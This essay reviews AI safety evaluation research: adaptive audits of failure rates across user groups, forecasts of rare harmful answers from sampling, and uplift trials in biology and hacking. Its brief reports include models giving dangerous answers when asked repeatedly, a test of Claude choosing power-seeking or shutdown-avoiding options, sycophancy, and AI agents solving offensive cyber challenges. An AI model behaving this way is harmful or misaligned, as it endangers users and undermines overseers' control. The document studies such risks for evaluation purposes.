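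Groups with few or no failures so far can also be worth testing, because a group with a true failure rate of 5% has a 36% chance of having no failures in its first 20 conversations. A common solution is to choose groups by the upper end of the confidence interval for their failure rate, which is high if a group has many failures or very little data.

Adaptive testing can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs, but the reduction varies. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much better two classifiers worked for some groups than for others, using a method that chose the texts that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. For a hate speech detector that they had deliberately made biased, the method needed 144 queries to measure the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. For GPT-4.1 mini, which had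 to guess people's professions from their biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, it needed 148 instead of 212. In both tests, the correct answers and people's groups were already known, which is rarely the case when a chatbot gives harmful advice.

Adaptive testing also makes ordinary significance tests invalid. An evaluator who checks the result after every conversation and stops once it is significant will eventually get a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets.

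Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the model fails at least one group more than 2% of the time, and bets that the rate is 15%. The evaluator starts with one imaginary dollar. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5, and each good answer multiplies it by 0.85 / 0.98 = 0.87. If no group's failure rate is above 2%, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, even if the evaluator switches groups or stops at any time. Three failures in 20 conversations would bring the total to about $37, which is enough to reject the claim that no group's rate is above 2%.

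Zhou and colleagues tried this approach on a language model system that extracted facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of fact. Without being given these categories, the adaptive method learned to concentrate on those with the lowest accuracy. Across their experiments, the method sometimes needed only 20 observations to reach a conclusion.

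However, they looked for problems that affected at least 5% of cases, and a problem in a much smaller group would be harder to find. In their simulations, systems with a real problem also often passed when the search strategy was less effective.

### How adaptive testing distorts failure rates

The betting test can show that a problem exists, but the measured failure rate may be far from the true one. If an evaluator tests a group until the first failure and then stops, the average estimate is

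*p* × ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true failure rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this example to show how early stopping can push an estimate up. At a true rate of 2%, the average estimate is about 8%, because an early failure produces a very high rate and ends the test before more good answers can bring it down. Picking out the group with the worst result also pushes the estimate up.

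Using early results to choose which groups to test further can make failure rates look lower than they are. Suppose an evaluator tests a group in 20 conversations and continues with another 80 only if there is at least one failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average estimate is about 3.6%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains this effect. Groups with many early failures get more tests, which correct estimates that were too high by chance, while groups with few early failures keep estimates that may be too low.

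Weighting can correct for uneven sampling if the evaluator records each conversation's probability of selection and keeps it above zero. In a simulation, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) found that adaptive checking with such weights cost about 10% less than checking at a fixed rate, with the same accuracy. A simpler approach is to use the adaptive search only to find suspicious groups, then estimate each group's failure rate from a preset number of new conversations. If a group is too small for a second sample, the evaluator should report how the search chose its cases and when it stopped, and should not present the rate measured in the search as the group's failure rate.

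## Are dangerous capabilities also concentrated in a few users or queries?

Dangerous capabilities are concentrated in a few queries. Most requests for dangerous information almost never get a harmful answer from a safety-trained model, but a few get one quite often. Researchers can roughly forecast the worst of these from a much smaller test. Nobody yet knows whether a few users get most of the dangerous help. Randomised trials in 2025 and 2026 compared people with and without AI on laboratory work and hacking, but were too small to show who benefited.

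### A probability for each query

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. A model generates its words partly at random, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer, which is an elicitation probability of 0.0001. A test that samples one answer per query would almost certainly miss the harmful one.

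Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast what a model will do when it receives far more queries than any test contains. They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

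aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is especially risky. If each of 500,000 queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 99.3%. As with failures among users, a low average can come from a small risk everywhere or a large risk in a few places. Developers can study and fix a few bad queries, but when a small risk is spread over every query, there are no obvious ones to study first.

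### Why the highest probabilities grow predictably

A larger set of queries usually contains more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They first convert each probability *p* into a score, which spreads out the very small probabilities:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then look at the tail, meaning the few queries with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that many different distributions have similar tails. In one common type, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

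ln(share of queries above the score) ≈ *a* × score + *b*

The theory also allows two other types of tail. Jones and colleagues chose this one partly by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training, so the best argument for it is that the forecasts work.

To forecast, they fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. The table shows an invented example with a factor of 0.75.

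| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But the developer could still use the probabilities behind those answers to predict that a million queries would include some much riskier ones.

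### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities for two Claude models and their pretrained versions, then used small samples of the queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

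A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the straight line did better than a bell curve fitted to all the scores, whose forecast depended on typical queries as well as extreme ones. The bell curve underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, so a model's behaviour on typical queries was a poor guide to its behaviour on the worst ones.

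Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the highest probability of the term appearing would exceed 50%.

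They also tested queries that were not attempts at misuse. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, which told it to help in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points for questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the test has not yet revealed a problem.

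### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often models give a harmful answer when simply asked the same question repeatedly. They asked five small open models the 313 harmful questions in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. They first took one answer per question at the least random setting, then sampled 10,000 answers at an ordinary setting.

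| | Questions with a harmful answer, one answer each | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama 3.1 8B counts every question that got at least one harmful answer, and for many of these questions, nearly all of the 10,000 answers were harmless. But a chatbot with millions of users gets similar questions repeatedly, so some people would receive the rare harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen at first, but after about 1,000 answers per question, it had given harmful answers to more of the questions than Qwen had.

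An LLM judge decided which of the 10,000 answers to each question were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of questions even if the model gave no harmful answers. However, the same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of Olmo's questions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%, unless Llama's harmless answers are easier to mistake for harmful ones.

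### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer answers

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Importance sampling is a way to estimate a small probability with fewer. The evaluator samples answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each harmful answer to correct for the alteration:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability from the altered copy

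estimate = sum of the weights of the harmful answers / number of answers sampled

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered copy once in ten. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In 500 answers from the copy, about 50 would be harmful, each with a weight of around 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate.

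Angell and colleagues found that this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The copy has to stay fairly close to the original, or a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Evaluators also need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't use this version of the method on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, which are more relevant to ordinary users. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions for each, all harmless in themselves. Importance sampling had the greatest advantage for sycophancy, the rarer of the two problems in this test.

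### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each. The rewordings kept the meaning and weren't meant to bypass the models' safeguards, but they still changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Because the 19% comes from the worst of 25 rewordings, it overstates the effect of a typical change, but thousands of users would phrase a question in many more than 25 ways.

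This is a reason to worry about groups of users who phrase things differently. Models already refuse harmful requests less consistently in some languages than in English. The way dialect speakers or people in distress phrase a request might also make a harmful answer more or less likely, and a test that uses one standard wording would miss this. Angell and colleagues did not study groups of users, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

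They did show that the results for some queries can predict the worst case among others. If the queries come independently from the same source, the probability that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a risk threshold is

1 − (share of queries at or below the threshold)ⁿ

For example, if 0.1% of queries are above the threshold, a set of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated the share above the threshold from 30% of the reworded questions, and their predictions for the other 70% were close to the actual results. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original question probably had rewordings in both parts.

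### Queries from people nobody sampled

Both forecasting methods assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. They suggest building tests from past conversations or a small trial release, but note that people may use a new model in new ways.

A forecast can miss a small group even if the test queries are a fair random sample. Suppose the invented model in the earlier example also has a small group of users who together send one in every 5,000 queries, and each of their queries has a 1 in 2 chance of getting a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores would then all come from other users, and the straight line would forecast a worst-query risk of 1 in 32,000 for 10,000 queries. But 10,000 queries would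 include about two from the group, so the true worst-query risk would probably be 1 in 2.

The straight-line forecast works if the riskiest queries are more extreme versions of the ones in the test. It can't predict the risk from a separate cluster of queries that the test didn't sample. A larger random sample would eventually include that cluster, unless the test draws from a source that excludes it. For example, a set of English queries written by a language model might leave out people with dementia. To forecast the risk for such a group, the evaluator needs a sample of the group's own queries.

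### How uplift trials work

Elicitation probabilities measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer, but not whether the person who receives it can use it. Researchers study this in uplift trials, in which they randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model and compare the two groups' performance. The people without a model normally still have the internet, so the difference shows what the model adds to an ordinary search.

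Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If the success rate rises from 2% to 6%, the uplift is 4 percentage points or threefold. Both figures are averages over everyone in the trial.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

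Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

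After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling of the success rate.

They then checked whether some people had benefited more from the models than others, using only the cell task because so few people had completed the later ones. The effect of the models did not differ significantly by reasoning ability or by previous experience of biology or language models. In both groups, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, and by about the same amount (an odds ratio of 1.95 without models and 1.84 with them). There was no sign that the models mainly helped the strongest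 reasoners or made up for weaker reasoning.

Some participants hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with them over the eight weeks. But participants who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Better results at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on work done at a computer. Participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. Novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the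 four tests that had an expert comparison.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers or compared several models, but this did not always lead them to the right answer.

The study can't show whether people from some backgrounds gained more than others. It had ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English and 47 from scientific and technical fields, but the two groups worked on different tasks. A difference in their gains could come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from the participants' backgrounds.

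Laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't teach, but that explains only part of the gap between the two biology studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reexamined the transcripts of the laboratory trial in November 2026 and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate on the same kind of question. Some participants may therefore have failed because the models weren't capable enough, so a repeat with newer models could turn out differently.

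### Do beginners or experts gain more from AI in hacking?

In the largest randomised trial in cyber security, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave security challenges to 157 people with different levels of skill between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants worked with AI and half without. Three of the challenges were complete, multi-step attacks. Hardly anyone finished the two harder ones, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

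The figures on the easiest attack suggest that beginners gained more than people with technical experience. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a similar pattern in a hacking contest with 958 human teams and 120 teams that used human-supervised AI agents.

| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: gain in the share who completed the easiest attack | 18 points | 5 points |
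| Trial: speed with AI compared with speed without it | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Contest: AI teams' solve rate compared with human teams' | 3.2 times (all teams) | 1.69 times (top 5%) |

None of these comparisons is strong evidence. The trial measured speed only among people who finished a challenge, and AI may have changed who finished. The contest was not randomised, so the teams that chose to use AI may have differed from the others in other ways. Ratios also shrink near the top of a scale that has a maximum, since a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't solve three times as many. The best human team in the contest still solved more challenges than the best team with AI.

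A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* ("script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled hacker), included only beginners. Its 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who had code written by a model got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which treated each task as one result, found no significant difference.

Even if beginners gain the most from AI, they are not necessarily the most dangerous users, because the level a person reaches with AI matters more for misuse than how much they improved. A beginner who can now complete an easy attack may still be far less capable than an expert who has gained a little on a hard one.

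### Could these trials detect a few people who gain a lot?

Suppose that AI enabled 5% of the novices in the laboratory trial to complete the core tasks every time and did nothing for the other 95%. The success rate with models would rise from 6.6% to about 11%. A trial with 76 or 77 people in each group would detect that rise about one time in four at best. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 600 people per group. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of its authors (METR, 2026), so one almost eight times as large would be very expensive.

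A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't show that the gain came from a few people, because the success rate would also rise to 11% if AI gave everyone a slightly better chance. Each person does the tasks either with models or without them, so researchers never see how that person would have done in the other group. They can look for traits that go with larger gains, but only among the traits they measured. A test for a gradual effect of experience, for example, could easily miss a handful of people with an unusual talent for working with AI.

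The trial also had little statistical power to answer simpler questions. Before it began, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Comparing subgroups takes even more data. In the cyber trial, an even split would give about 39 people for each combination of skill level and access to AI. If about 30% of each group completed the easiest attack, the 13-point difference between beginners' and technical participants' gains from AI would have a standard error of about 15 points. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take around 1,560 people, ten times as many as took part.

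A better design would have each person do many similar tasks, some with AI and some without, in random order. Researchers could then estimate each person's gain. Zhang and colleagues did something like this with their ten non-scientists, who alternated between working with and without AI. But if one person in 20 gains a great deal, a group of ten has a 60% chance of including no such person. If only one person in 1,000 does, even a group of 77 has a 93% chance of including none.

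Researchers could deliberately recruit such people, just as evaluators can recruit extra members of a small user group. The obvious candidates are people with laboratory or hacking experience and people who are very good at using AI. METR argues that researchers should start developing trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the task is new research. METR also notes that a trial like the one in the laboratory measures the combination of the model's capability and the participants' skill at using it. It may therefore underestimate what people could do after a few months of practice, or with better tools built around the model.

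### Yesterday's experts and today's beginners

The group that can use a capability may change within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the challenges from the cyber trial with AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The people running them gave simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and did little more than restart the agents when they got stuck.

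The trial participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with chatbots from 2025. Any advantage a few skilled people may have had in using those chatbots would now have disappeared on these challenges. But nobody was defending the systems in the challenges, so the results don't show that a beginner could break into a company that monitors its network.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, and the cyber trial alone lasted about five months. By the time researchers identify which users can elicit a dangerous capability, a newer model may allow users without the same skill to elicit it too.

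### Worst case or average?

Averages can hide dangerous capabilities, just as they can hide harm to small groups of users. A harmful answer can be very rare on average and still common for a few queries, and the average uplift could be small even if a few people gain a great deal. The same calculations apply to both problems, but the people involved behave differently and the harms are different.

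A capability belongs to the model, although people differ in how well they can draw it out. Evaluators can therefore test for it without studying the whole user population. They can give the model good tools and instructions, switch off its filters and see what it can do, as Sperisen and colleagues did with simple instructions alone. The result won't always be an upper limit on what people can do with the model. On a broad set of expert questions used by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Tests for harm to users, however, must include the user, because the user's wording, beliefs and reactions help to cause the failure.

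People who want to misuse a model look for its weak points by rewording a question, trying another model or asking again. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, that is the chance of a harmful answer for someone in a crisis who asks once, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 74% of questions within 10,000 attempts, compared with 1.6% when it answered each question once. The first figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, and the second is closer to what an ordinary user would experience. Vulnerable users don't search for the worst answer, so an evaluator has to find out which answers these users get when they write as they normally do.

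Bad advice to individual users usually harms one person at a time, so the number of failures gives some indication of the total damage. But a single successful attack with a biological weapon could kill a very large number of people, and the one person who carried it out would barely affect an average over all users. For this kind of risk, developers need to know the most that a capable and determined person could achieve.

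Tests of dangerous capabilities are already designed, at least in part, to measure this worst case. The laboratory trial removed the models' filters and let participants switch between the best models available. But it measured ordinary novices after four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Making such a forecast from an average uplift requires further assumptions about who gains the skill and whether any of them intend to do harm.

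A worst-case standard that allowed no harmful answers would not work for everyday harm to users, because no large chatbot could meet it. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce about one harmful answer a day. The worst-group rate is a more practical equivalent because it identifies the people at highest risk without making every bad answer a reason to withdraw the model.

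Evaluators could also borrow importance sampling, which can estimate how often a model gives a sycophantic answer to a particular message. A developer could apply it to messages written by people who have recovered from a psychotic episode, and learn how risky each message is without sampling thousands of answers. The developer would still need messages from many different people.
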